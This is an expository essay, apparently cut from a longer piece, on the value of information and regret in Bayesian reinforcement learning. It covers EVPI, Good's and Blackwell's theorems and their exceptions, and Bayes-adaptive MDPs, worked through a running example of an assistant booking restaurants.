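# The value of information and the cost of reward uncertainty in Bayesian reinforcement learning

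## Acting with and without full knowledge

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that choose a sequence of actions, receive a numerical reward for each, and try to collect as much reward as they can. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent starts out unsure which problem it faces, so it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and updates them as evidence comes in. On average, it collects less reward than an agent that knows the truth from the start, or at best the same amount.

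In the 1950s and 1960s, decision theorists worked out how much is lost by acting without full knowledge in single choices, such as how much to bid for a contract. They called this the value of information. Machine learning researchers later studied the same loss in agents that learn by trial and error, and called it regret. In some more recent work, the agent is uncertain about the reward itself, often because the reward represents what a person wants.

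### The model

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a distribution of rewards for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The survey's running example is an online shop. The state is what the retailer knows about a customer, such as age and basket contents. The action is the product to suggest next, the transition probabilities describe how customers respond, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

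A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In the simplest case, the choice depends only on the current state. An agent that learns needs a policy that also depends on everything the agent has seen so far.

Because chance affects every step, a policy determines only the probability of each possible total reward. The policy's expected value is the average of these totals, weighted by their probabilities. When the process runs for a long time, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later, and a reward of 10 at every step forever adds up to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

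The symbol θ stands for whatever the agent does not know, which may be the transition probabilities, the reward function (the rule that attaches a reward to each action in each state), or both. The agent's probabilities over θ are called its prior before it sees any evidence and its posterior afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the agent's prior is 0.6 that a person wants a quiet evening and 0.4 that they want a lively one, and the person then mentions a headache. If people who want a quiet evening make that remark twice as often as people who want a lively one, the odds move from 3:2 to 3:1, and the posterior probability of "quiet" is 0.75.

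### What the truth would be worth

Now take away the headache and let an assistant book a restaurant for this person. There are three places, and the booking is final.

| | Person wants quiet (0.6) | Person wants lively (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet place | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Lively place | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Mixed place | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The two middle columns show the two possible reward functions, and the last column shows their average under the prior, the mean reward function. An assistant that doesn't know the person's mood does best to book the mixed place and earn 7, although nobody who knew the mood would book it. An assistant that learned the mood first would book the quiet or the lively place to match and earn 10 either way, which is 3 more.

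To put this generally, let V(π, θ) be the expected total reward of policy π when the truth is θ, and let E stand for the average over the prior. Then:

- best value without information = max over π of E[V(π, θ)]
- clairvoyant value = E[max over π of V(π, θ)]
- expected value of perfect information (EVPI) = clairvoyant value − best value without information

All that changes between the first line and the second is the order of averaging and maximising. Without information a single policy has to serve for every θ, while a clairvoyant agent can use a different policy for each. The EVPI cannot be negative, because the clairvoyant agent is free to use the same policy every time. (A theorem of I. J. Good extends this to free evidence that falls short of the whole truth.)

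One can also compute the EVPI from opportunity loss, the gap between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded in the same circumstances. In machine learning, this gap is called regret. Choosing the mixed place loses 3 whatever the mood. Choosing the quiet place loses 0 or 10, which averages to 4, and choosing the lively place loses 6 on average. The smallest of these averages, 3, is the EVPI. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000; first published in 1961) covers opportunity loss and the value of information in one chapter.

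The EVPI depends on the available options as much as on the agent's uncertainty. If q is the probability that the person wants quiet, the EVPI is 10 minus the largest of 10q, 10(1 − q) and 7. It stays at 3 from q = 0.3 to q = 0.7, then falls, reaching 1 at q = 0.9. An assistant at even odds is less sure than one at 0.7, but knowing the truth is worth the same to both. Without the mixed place, the EVPI at q = 0.6 would rise to 4. If the mixed place were worth 9, the EVPI would drop to 1, because the agent loses less by not knowing when a good compromise is available. If the person's mood raised or lowered the value of all three places equally, knowing it would not change the booking and would be worth nothing.

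Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, made this point in "Information Value Theory" (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He objected to the habit of applying Claude Shannon's theory of communication to decisions. In Shannon's theory, the information in an event depends only on its probability, so losing one's savings on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry equal information if they are equally likely. Howard thought a theory of probabilities that ignored consequences could not describe which uncertainty matters to a decision maker.

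### A bid with two unknowns

In Howard's own example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. Its prior is uniform between 0 and 1 for the cost and uniform between 0 and 2 for the lowest rival bid, and the two are independent. If the company bids b, it wins with probability 1 − b/2 and makes an average profit of b − 1/2 when it wins. Its expected profit is the product of these, which is largest at b = 5/4, where it equals 9/32, or 27/96.

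Suppose a clairvoyant offers to reveal one of the unknowns. If the company learns its cost, its best bid is 1 plus half that cost, and its expected profit rises from 27/96 to 28/96. If it learns the rival bid instead, it bids just below that figure whenever the figure exceeds its average cost of 1/2, and otherwise stays out. This doubles its original expected profit to 54/96. The range of the rival bid is only twice as wide as that of the cost, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. Howard explains that the company can do more with this knowledge, because it can decide for certain whether it gets the contract, while knowing the cost only keeps it from bidding too low.

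If the clairvoyant reveals both numbers, the expected profit is 56/96. The gain of 29/96 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 1/96 and 27/96, because a company that knows both numbers never signs a contract at a loss. Values of information therefore do not necessarily add, even when the unknowns are independent. Likewise, for an agent unsure of both its reward and its environment, one cannot find the value of resolving both uncertainties by valuing each separately and adding the results.

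Howard used the price of clairvoyance, which nobody can actually buy, as an upper limit on what any survey, test or expert could be worth. He compared it to the ideal Carnot engine, against which engineers judge real engines. In the restaurant example, asking around is worth at most 3.

People have defined the value of information in different ways. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives Schlaifer (1959) as an example for the expected gain in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) for the gain in expected utility, and Howard (1967) for the buying price, which is the most one should pay for the information. These definitions can give different values for someone who dislikes risk. A reinforcement learning agent maximises expected total reward, so the difference between two expected values is enough to define the value of information.

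### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The EVPI compares the clairvoyant agent with an agent that learns nothing. Most reinforcement learning agents learn as they act, so a different shortfall is relevant to them.

In a single fixed world, regret is what the best policy for that world would have earned minus what the agent earned. A policy's Bayesian regret is the average of this regret over the prior. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) defines the minimum Bayesian regret as the lowest average that any policy can reach. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) write this minimum as the best expected total reward for an agent that knows θ minus the best expected total for an agent that knows only its own history of states, actions and rewards.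 This difference does not depend on any particular algorithm, and they interpret it as a problem's inherent difficulty due to not knowing θ.

The second agent, the best possible learner, is known as the Bayes-optimal agent. *Inferential Induction* (2020) defines its value as the highest expected value that any adaptive policy achieves under the agent's current belief. The agent can never do better than a planner who has the true model. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that the two do equally well when the prior puts all its weight on the truth. They also do equally well whenever one policy is best under every hypothesis.

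With a single booking, the assistant has no chance to learn along the way, so the EVPI and the minimum Bayesian regret are both 3. They differ if the same person dines out ten times with a fixed taste and the assistant can see how much they enjoy each meal. An assistant that could not use what it saw would book the mixed place every time and earn 70 against the clairvoyant's 100, so the EVPI is 30. An assistant that can learn does better by trying the quiet place first. It earns 6 on average that evening, knows the person's taste from then on, and earns 90 over the other nine, for a total of 96 and a minimum Bayesian regret of 4. Over a hundred dinners, the EVPI would be 300 and the minimum Bayesian regret would still be 4.

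A particular algorithm can have more Bayesian regret than ignorance alone causes. Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true. At a single dinner it draws "quiet" with probability 0.6 and "lively" with probability 0.4, and books the matching place. It is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and earns 5.2 on average, so its Bayesian regret is 4.8. It never books the mixed place, because that place is not the best one under either hypothesis. Of the 4.8, the assistant's ignorance accounts for 3 and the algorithm for the other 1.8. Over ten dinners, posterior sampling does much better relative to the best learner. Its first booking has an expected regret of 4.8 and reveals the person's taste, so it makes no mistakes after that. Its total regret is therefore 4.8, compared with 4 for the best learner.

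Gouverneur and colleagues use this relation to bound the minimum Bayesian regret from above. An agent that reduces its history to one sampled hypothesis cannot do better than an agent that keeps the history, because processing information cannot raise the best attainable reward. Posterior sampling also acts as if the sample were true, which is only one of the ways an agent could use it. The regret of posterior sampling is therefore at least the minimum. So a low regret for some algorithm is good evidence that a problem is easy, but a high regret may only mean that the algorithm is poor.

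All of these numbers depend on the prior. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* also defines a worst-case version for anyone who distrusts the prior. It uses the prior that is worst for the agent, even when the agent follows its best policy for that prior. For one dinner, the worst case is 3, at any q from 0.3 to 0.7. For ten dinners, it is 5, at even odds.

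The phrase "value of information" also has a second meaning, distinct from the EVPI. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, studies agents that only partly observe the state of the world, and defines the value of information as how much more the Bayes-optimal policy earns than a naive policy, which plans as if no future observation would change its beliefs. Over the ten dinners, the naive policy always books the mixed place and earns 70, so the value of information in this sense is 96 − 70 = 26. Learning therefore recovers 26 of the 30, and the remaining 4 is the minimum Bayesian regret. The two add up to exactly 30 because a meal at the mixed place reveals nothing. In other problems, the naive policy may come across evidence it had not planned for, and then it earns more than an agent that never learns.

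### Unknown rewards and unknown environments

So far θ could be anything, but it matters whether the agent is unsure of its reward or of its environment, partly for a mathematical reason. The expected value of a policy is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the chance of collecting it. If only the rewards are uncertain, the value of a fixed policy averaged over all the possible reward functions equals its value under the mean reward function. An agent that is unsure only of its reward and has no way to learn more can therefore do no better than to plan as if the mean reward function were the true one.

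Transition probabilities cannot be averaged in this way, because the chance of a path is the product of the chances of its steps. Suppose a bus runs either every evening or never, with even odds. The chance that it runs on two evenings in a row is 1/2. For an "average" bus that runs each evening with probability 1/2, that chance would be only 1/4, so using the average would halve the estimated chance of success for a plan that depends on catching the bus twice.

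The other difference is in what the agent observes. An agent usually learns about its environment by acting in it, as a person learns whether the bus runs by waiting at the stop. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that, with a suitable prior, the agent only has to keep a count for each outcome. If it starts with one imaginary evening on which the bus came and one on which it did not, and the bus then comes on three evenings out of four, the counts are 4 and 2 and the estimated chance of a bus is 2/3. Every wait at the stop updates the counts, whether or not the agent meant to learn anything.

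Nothing similar guarantees that the agent will see its reward, though the standard formulations tend to assume that it will. In the survey's basic model of repeated choice, a known function turns each observed outcome into a reward, and unknown rewards appear among the extensions. Gouverneur and colleagues include the rewards in the history from which the agent learns. But the assistant can't directly observe a person's enjoyment of an evening as it can observe a bus. If it makes its ten bookings and never hears how any of them went, it learns nothing about the person's taste. The minimum Bayesian regret is then 30, the full EVPI, instead of 4, and only other evidence, such as an answer from the person, could reduce it.

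## When free information cannot lower expected value (from 1951)

A person's answer rarely settles what they want. The remark about a headache made "quiet" more likely but not certain. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain in expected value from one such piece of evidence. To compute it, one finds the best choice after each possible observation, averages the values of those choices, and subtracts the expected value of the best choice without the evidence.

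Suppose that 40% of people who want a quiet evening mention a headache, compared with 20% of people who want a lively one. The assistant hears the remark with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. If it does, the probability of "quiet" rises to 0.75 and the assistant books the quiet place, which is worth 7.5. If it doesn't, the probability of "quiet" drops to about 0.53 and the mixed place remains best, at 7. The expected value is 0.32 × 7.5 + 0.68 × 7 = 7.16, so the EVSI is 7.16 − 7 = 0.16, a small part of the EVPI of 3.

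The remark does not always help. In 24 evenings out of 100 it comes from someone who wants quiet, and the assistant earns 10 instead of 7. In another 8 it comes from someone who wants a lively evening, and the assistant earns 0 instead of 7. Here the gains outweigh the losses. Good's theorem gives conditions under which free evidence cannot lower expected value, because the losses never outweigh the gains.

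### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The statistician David Blackwell had earlier studied the more general problem of when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose, in "Comparison of Experiments" (1951) and a 1953 paper. He defined an experiment by the probability of each observation under each possible state of the world. Experiment A is at least as informative as experiment B if someone who sees only A's result could simulate B by randomly altering that result. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when A is worth at least as much as B in every decision problem. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (Shaiderman and Solan, 2026) treats this as the classical result that more information can only help.

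Suppose a friend can tell the person's mood with 90% accuracy. An assistant that asks the friend does best to follow the answer, which earns it 9 on average, so the EVSI is 2. If a flatmate relays the answer and reverses it one time in five, its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The assistant still follows the answer "quiet", but chooses the mixed place when it hears "lively", and the EVSI drops to 0.60. The flatmate's version cannot be worth more than the friend's answer in any other decision, because an assistant with the friend's answer could randomly reverse it one time in five itself.

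Many pairs of experiments have no such order. Suppose half the people who want quiet yawn, half the people who want a lively evening hum, and nobody else does either. One experiment is to watch for a yawn, and the other is to listen for a hum. With all three places open, the yawn is worth 0.9 and the hum 1.0. If the lively place closes, the yawn is still worth 0.9 but the hum only 0.4. This reversal supports Howard's objection to measuring information by probabilities alone.

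An experiment whose result never depends on the truth provides no information, and anyone can reproduce its result without running it. By Blackwell's theorem, every experiment is therefore worth at least as much as learning nothing.

### Good's theorem and its proof

I. J. Good proved this last point directly in a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). Philosophers had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, and Good answered that doing so leads to better decisions on average. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990) that the statistician L. J. Savage had already proved a form of the result in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

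The proof takes a few lines. Let b be the agent's belief, that is, its probabilities over θ. A policy π has expected value Σ b(θ)V(π, θ), which is linear in b, and the best value the agent can expect is

φ(b) = max over π of Σ b(θ)V(π, θ).

A maximum of linear functions is convex. With two hypotheses, the graph of each policy is a straight line, and φ follows whichever line is highest. In the restaurant example, φ is 10 minus the EVPI, so its graph slopes down, runs level, then slopes up. A straight line between any two points on this curve never passes below the curve.

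Evidence replaces b with one of several posteriors b′. Before the agent sees the evidence, the average of these posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior. For the headache, 0.32 × 0.75 + 0.68 × 0.53 is 0.6, allowing for rounding. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so

E[φ(b′)] ≥ φ(E[b′]) = φ(b).

The left side is the expected value of deciding after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the expected value of deciding before. They are equal exactly when one policy is best after every possible result. A friend who is right only 55% of the time would move the probability of "quiet" to 0.65 or 0.55. The mixed place is best in both cases, so the advice has no value. A friend who is always right would move the probability to 0 or 1, and the gain would be the EVPI.

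Since π can be a policy that keeps learning, the theorem also covers reinforcement learning. Free evidence at the start cannot lower the best possible learner's expected return. It leaves the clairvoyant value unchanged on average, so it cannot raise the minimum Bayesian regret on average, though particular evidence may still raise it. If an assistant is 90% sure of "quiet" and then hears something that lowers this to 70%, its expected loss from ignorance at a single dinner rises from 1 to 3.

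The evidence doesn't have to make anything certain, either. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, such as a tone of voice that suggests someone is tired without establishing it. Skyrms weakens the requirement further, so that the agent only has to trust the coming change in its beliefs. If it supposes that its future probability for something will be 0.8, its present probability on that supposition should also be 0.8. Its future beliefs then average to its present ones. Because the expected value of the best action is a convex function of the agent's beliefs, the change cannot lower that value on average.

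### Where the conditions fail

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the theorem's conditions. The information must be free, the agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states, the agent must follow through on its plan to update and choose rationally, and its prior must be proper and countably additive. A proper prior has probabilities that sum to one, and countable additivity means that the usual rule for adding the probabilities of separate possibilities also holds for infinite lists of them.

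Even when all of these hold, the guarantee covers only the agent's own expectations, so free information can still harm an agent whose prior is badly wrong. An observer who thought that only 30% of such people want a quiet evening would expect the headache remark to do harm. By the observer's estimate, the assistant gains 3 on each of 12 evenings out of 100 and loses 7 on each of 14 others, an average net loss of 0.62 per evening.

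A useful observation may not be worth its cost. If waiting for the remark cost 0.5, the assistant would lose 0.34 by waiting. Observing something can also spoil it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. After reading a free plot summary, she would rather have the biography. Her knowing who the villain is ruins the book, and Schwarz draws a wider point from this. Good's proof treats learning as finding out which of several answers is true, and leaves out any effect of the agent's knowing the answer.

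In another of Schwarz's cases, acts and states are not independent. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes someone would take if nothing favoured either, and puts $1 in that box. Without further evidence, the person can expect to get the dollar. A bystander who saw the boxes being filled offers a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. Anyone who reads the note will follow it and can expect only 90 cents, because they would have chosen the right box without it, and the note sends them to the wrong one 10% of the time.

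Skyrms describes a similar case based on Newcomb's problem. One box visibly holds $1,000. A second, opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a test predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news of choosing it would be, so its followers take only the opaque box. They would refuse a free look inside it first, because they would then take both boxes whatever they saw, and expecting to do so is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Schwarz reports that Skyrms tries to restore the theorem by letting the states describe causal relations, but Schwarz finds the argument loose and thinks his other cases count against it. An MDP with unknown θ normally excludes all these predictors, because θ does not depend on how the agent is disposed to choose.

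Faulty updating is a more ordinary danger. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, but simple gullibility is enough. An assistant that believes everything it hears from the friend who is right 55% of the time will earn 5.5, when it could have earned 7 by ignoring the friend. Free evidence with an EVSI of zero has lowered its payoff by 1.5. So the agent must also expect to reason well later, or it has reason to avoid the evidence. The philosopher Sven Neth has applied exceptions to Good's theorem to AI systems that are unsure of their reward.

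Violating the condition on priors can be just as damaging. Suppose two tickets, X and Y, each have a whole number on them, and an agent considers every whole number equally likely. By symmetry, it gives probability 1/2 to Y being larger. It is offered a bet that pays 1 if Y is larger and loses 2 otherwise, and it declines because the expected value is −0.5. Now suppose it can look at ticket X for free. If X is 7, only finitely many numbers are 7 or less and infinitely many are larger, so the agent becomes certain that Y is larger and accepts the bet. It would do the same for any value of X. It can therefore foresee that looking will lead it to accept a bet that it now expects to lose on.

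Here the probability that Y is larger goes to 1 after every observation, so the posteriors cannot average to the prior of 1/2. A countably additive prior rules this out, because equal probabilities for infinitely many numbers cannot sum to one. London and Mohseni credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) with showing that Good's theorem can fail for priors that are not countably additive. An agent with a finite list of possible reward functions, and probabilities that sum to one, does not have this problem.

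### When other people react

Good's theorem compares deciding now with deciding later from the same options. If other people learn the same news, they may act on it, and the options may change. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked this out for markets in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In his example, a community of identical traders faces two possible futures. Each trader has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 units in future a, which has probability 0.6, or 80 in future b. They can trade claims to corn that are valid in only one future. A claim to one unit in future a costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit in future b costs 0.5.

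A trader who secretly learns that future a is coming knows that claims on future b are worthless. The trader can sell claims to 80 units in future b for 40 units of present corn, and use that corn to buy claims to 133 more units in future a. Averaged over both possible pieces of news, private knowledge raises the trader's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, but only at the other traders' expense. If everyone learns the news together, prices adjust at once, everyone keeps what they had, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

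Public news can also make everyone worse off. Suppose one farmer will have 100 sacks of grain if the summer is wet and none if it is dry, and a neighbour will have the reverse. Wet and dry summers are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the sacks they end up with. If they agree to share before they know the weather, each gets 50 sacks for certain, with a utility of about 7.1. If a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer with the good harvest has no reason to share. Before that forecast, each farmer therefore has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, and an expected utility of 5. Hirshleifer concluded that cautious traders in this position would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

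He added that when people can still change what they produce, the benefit of better investments must be weighed against this loss. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) combines the two effects in one model. Public information helps people prepare for a shock but limits their ability to trade the risk away. The paper gives conditions under which the second effect outweighs the first, so even precise, free public information is undesirable.

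### A state that changes during the observations

So far the unknown state has stayed fixed while the agent learned about it. Shaiderman and Solan study a state that changes. Their decision maker tracks a target, such as a submarine, that can be in any of k places. Each day it moves with fixed probabilities that depend only on where it is. On each of n days she names a place and learns only whether the target is there. Only the guess on day n counts, for a reward between 0 and 1. Let v(n) be the best expected reward. Increasing n by one gives her one more observation but also moves the final guess a day further into the future.

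Suppose first that the starting probabilities are stationary, meaning that they stay the same from day to day if she observes nothing. Then v(n) never falls as n grows, because she can ignore what she sees on an extra first day and face the shorter problem with the same beliefs. Shaiderman and Solan also prove that v(n) comes within (1 − 1/k)^(n−1) of its limit. To see why, suppose she guesses at random until she first finds the submarine. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/k wherever the submarine is, so she misses on all of the first n − 1 days with probability (1 − 1/k)^(n−1). Once she finds it, she knows its position, and they show that from then on she can expect at least the limiting value on average. With four places, ten observations bring v(n) within 0.75^10, or about 0.056, of its limit. Whether the bound can be improved is an open problem.

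They also prove that if one more day of observation adds nothing, further days will add nothing either. In one chain with four states, the chance of a correct final guess rises from 0.4888 with one observation to about 0.5001 with two, and more observations do not raise it further. In another chain, where a walker on a ring of four places steps left or right at random, the chance keeps rising towards 1/2 but never reaches it.

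From other starting points, v(n) can fall at every step. Shaiderman and Solan's example has two states, and the decision maker earns 1 for a correct final guess. The chain stays in state 1 with probability 2/3 and moves from state 2 to state 1 with probability 1/2. The prior is 2/3 for state 1 and 1/3 for state 2.

- With n = 1 she guesses state 1 and is right with probability 2/3, or about 0.667.
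- With n = 2 she first learns where the chain is, since with two states a wrong guess is as informative as a right one. Her final guess is right with probability 2/3 after state 1 and 1/2 after state 2, so v(2) = 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 0.611.
- With n = 3 the chain is in state 1 on the second day with probability 11/18, so v(3) = 11/18 × 2/3 + 7/18 × 1/2 = 65/108, or about 0.602.

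In general, v(n) = 0.6 + (1/15)(1/6)^(n−1), which falls towards 0.6. The decline comes entirely from the delay, because the prior favours state 1 more strongly than the chain does in the long run. Shaiderman and Solan describe this as a negative value of information, but for a fixed final day the observations are worth exactly zero, which is consistent with Good's theorem. After either state, guessing state 1 is at least as good as guessing state 2, so she would do equally well by ignoring the observations and always guessing state 1.

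### Refining one's own values

Good's theorem assumes that the options and their values are fixed. London and Mohseni consider an agent that has not yet thought through what its options involve. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that one way of dividing it suits them both, because the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

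In their model, an agent currently gives an act A the value U₀(A). Reflection splits A into two more specific acts, worth u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability that the agent would carry out A in the first way. The agent does not know these numbers in advance but has probabilities for them. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions:

- The refinement reflection principle: U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. The agent does not expect reflection to raise or lower its valuation of A on average.
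- Refinement uncertainty: the probability that u₁ and u₂ differ is greater than zero.

If A is currently the agent's best act and q is strictly between 0 and 1, reflecting before choosing has a strictly higher expected value than choosing A immediately. The larger of two numbers is never less than their weighted average, and it is greater whenever they differ. Hence E[max(u₁, u₂)] is greater than E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂], which equals U₀(A) by the reflection principle. If each round of reflection lowers value by a fixed amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least that amount.

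Suppose the mixed restaurant, worth 7, has a terrace and a dining room. One suits the person and is worth 9, and the other is worth 5. If the assistant doesn't reflect, it is equally likely to book either. By reflecting, it learns which is better, so the expected value rises from 7 to 9. Without the reflection principle, the assistant could instead expect reflection to show that the two are worth only 6 and 4, and its best value would fall from 7 to 6. The principle rules out this case by assumption. The claim that reflection cannot hurt therefore depends only on this principle and the fact that a maximum is at least as large as an average.

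In Good's proof, the corresponding step follows from Bayes' rule. London and Mohseni have to assume it, though they point to similar principles for belief. One defense of the assumption is that an agent that expects to value an act less after careful thought should value it less already. This defense works only if the agent trusts the process that will change its values, since someone who expects to be flattered or worn down into new values has no reason to adopt them in advance.

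The strict gain comes from having more options and does not require uncertainty about values. The second assumption holds even if the assistant is certain that the terrace is worth 9 and the dining room 5. The assistant gains 2 because it can now ask for the terrace. If the restaurant assigned tables by lot, the assistant would gain nothing from the same reflection.

Conversely, suppose the mixed place is worth either 10 or 4, with even odds, wherever the person sits. Then u₁ always equals u₂, so London and Mohseni's theorem does not apply. An assistant that learned the true value would still do better, because it would book the mixed place when it is worth 10 and the quiet place, worth 6, when the mixed place is worth only 4. It would earn 8 on average instead of 7. Good's theorem covers this case once θ includes the reward function. London and Mohseni write that no similar guarantee existed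 for uncertainty about values, though they cite Cyert and DeGroot, who in the 1970s treated a person's own values as unknown and learned by Bayes' rule. Good's theorem already provides the guarantee for an agent that can list its possible reward functions. London and Mohseni's theorem is new for agents that discover distinctions between options they had treated as one.

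## Learning as planning over beliefs (from the 1950s)

Good's theorem covers evidence that arrives before the agent acts. An agent that learns by trial gets its evidence from its own actions, and an informative action may yield little immediate reward. The agent therefore has to weigh each action's immediate reward against how useful the resulting evidence will be later. In the 1950s, mathematicians turned this into an ordinary planning problem by making the agent's beliefs part of its state, so that a change in belief counts as a consequence of acting.

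### Adding the belief to the state

The oldest problem of this kind is the two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces it to Thompson, a Yale biostatistician who posed it in 1933. In its medical form, patients arrive one at a time, and the aim is to cure as many as possible using two treatments with unknown success rates. Jacko repeats Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany. Richard Bellman studied it in 1956 as the "two-machine problem".

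Bellman and Kalaba soon gave a general method in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, a RAND Corporation paper revised in February 1959. They considered processes in which each decision has random effects with fixed but unknown probabilities. They paired the physical state with an "information pattern" that holds the decision maker's current beliefs about those probabilities. After each decision, the system moves and the beliefs update by a known rule. Bellman's principle of optimality applies to the pair, so whatever the first decision and its result, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the new state and beliefs.

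A computer cannot easily store a value for every possible probability distribution, so Bellman and Kalaba looked for cases where a few numbers summarise the beliefs. In one example, a controller tries to keep a quantity near zero. At each step the quantity is multiplied by a known factor, chance adds 1 or 0, and the controller adds a correction of limited size. The controller does not know the probability of a 1. By Bayes' rule, its posterior after m ones and n zeros depends only on the prior and these two counts, so three numbers describe the whole situation: the quantity, m and n.

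This controller has no reason to experiment, because whatever correction it makes, it can work out from each new reading whether chance added a 1. The restaurant assistant, however, learns the person's taste only if it books the quiet or the lively place.

Uncertainty about the reward was part of this subject from the start. Bellman and Kalaba also noted that a decision maker may not know the purpose of the process, and Kalaba's *Some aspects of adaptive control processes* (1959) included a case in which the controller only partly knows its objective.

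In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) trace the Bayes-adaptive MDP to Bellman and Kalaba and to Martin (1967). The model's current name appears in the subtitle of *Optimal learning*, Duff's (2002) doctoral thesis on how to compute the model's solutions.

### The Bellman equation and one update

A Bayes-adaptive MDP is an MDP whose states, called hyper-states, are pairs (s, φ), where s is the physical state and φ is the agent's belief. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the version in which the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. In this version, φ is a table of counts, with one entry φ(s, a, s′) for each state, action and next state. These counts define Dirichlet distributions, or Beta distributions when there are only two outcomes.

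The best expected total reward from a hyper-state satisfies the Bellman equation

V\*(s, φ) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, φ) V\*(s′, φ′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The probability p(s′ | s, a, φ) is the count φ(s, a, s′) divided by the total of the counts for action a in state s. The new belief φ′ is φ with 1 added to φ(s, a, s′).

In the survey's example of an online shop, a customer who sees an advertisement can add a product to the basket, keep browsing or check out. Suppose the retailer starts with a count of 1 for each response to a certain advertisement, so it gives each a probability of 1/3. If the customer adds the product, the counts become 2, 1 and 1. The next time a customer in the same state sees that advertisement, the estimates are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The counts for other advertisements stay the same. Before showing the advertisement, the retailer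 can list the three tables of counts that might result, and it gives each a probability of 1/3.

So the agent knows the transition probabilities of the larger MDP, even though it does not know those of the original. Any method that solves an ordinary MDP can in principle solve the larger one. The solution is the Bayes-optimal policy, and the minimum Bayesian regret is the clairvoyant value minus V\* at the prior.

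When the reward is also unknown, Lidayan and colleagues replace R(s, a) with its average under the current posterior. They also replace the counts with the full history of states, actions and rewards, because the history determines the posterior.

### Exploration without a bonus

Many learning algorithms explore because their designers add a reward bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) puts Bayes-adaptive methods in a separate category, "deliberate exploration". The Bellman equation above accounts for the benefit of learning through φ′ rather than through a bonus, because the agent's later choices depend on what it has learned.

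Suppose an assistant can book a familiar restaurant, which a person enjoys on 55% of evenings, or a new one that it knows nothing about. Its belief about the new restaurant has a count of 1 for a good evening and 1 for a bad one, so its estimate is 50%. A good evening is worth 1 and a bad one 0. For one evening, the familiar restaurant is better. For two evenings with no discounting, the calculation changes:

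- Starting with the familiar restaurant is worth 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10.
- Starting with the new one is worth 0.50 on the first evening. After a good evening, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the assistant books it again. After a bad one, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the assistant goes back to the familiar restaurant. The second evening is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.608, for a total of 1.108.

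The assistant gives up 0.05 on the first evening and expects to gain 0.058 on the second. It gains because it can return to the new restaurant if the first evening goes well and drop it if not. Good's proof relies on the same convexity.

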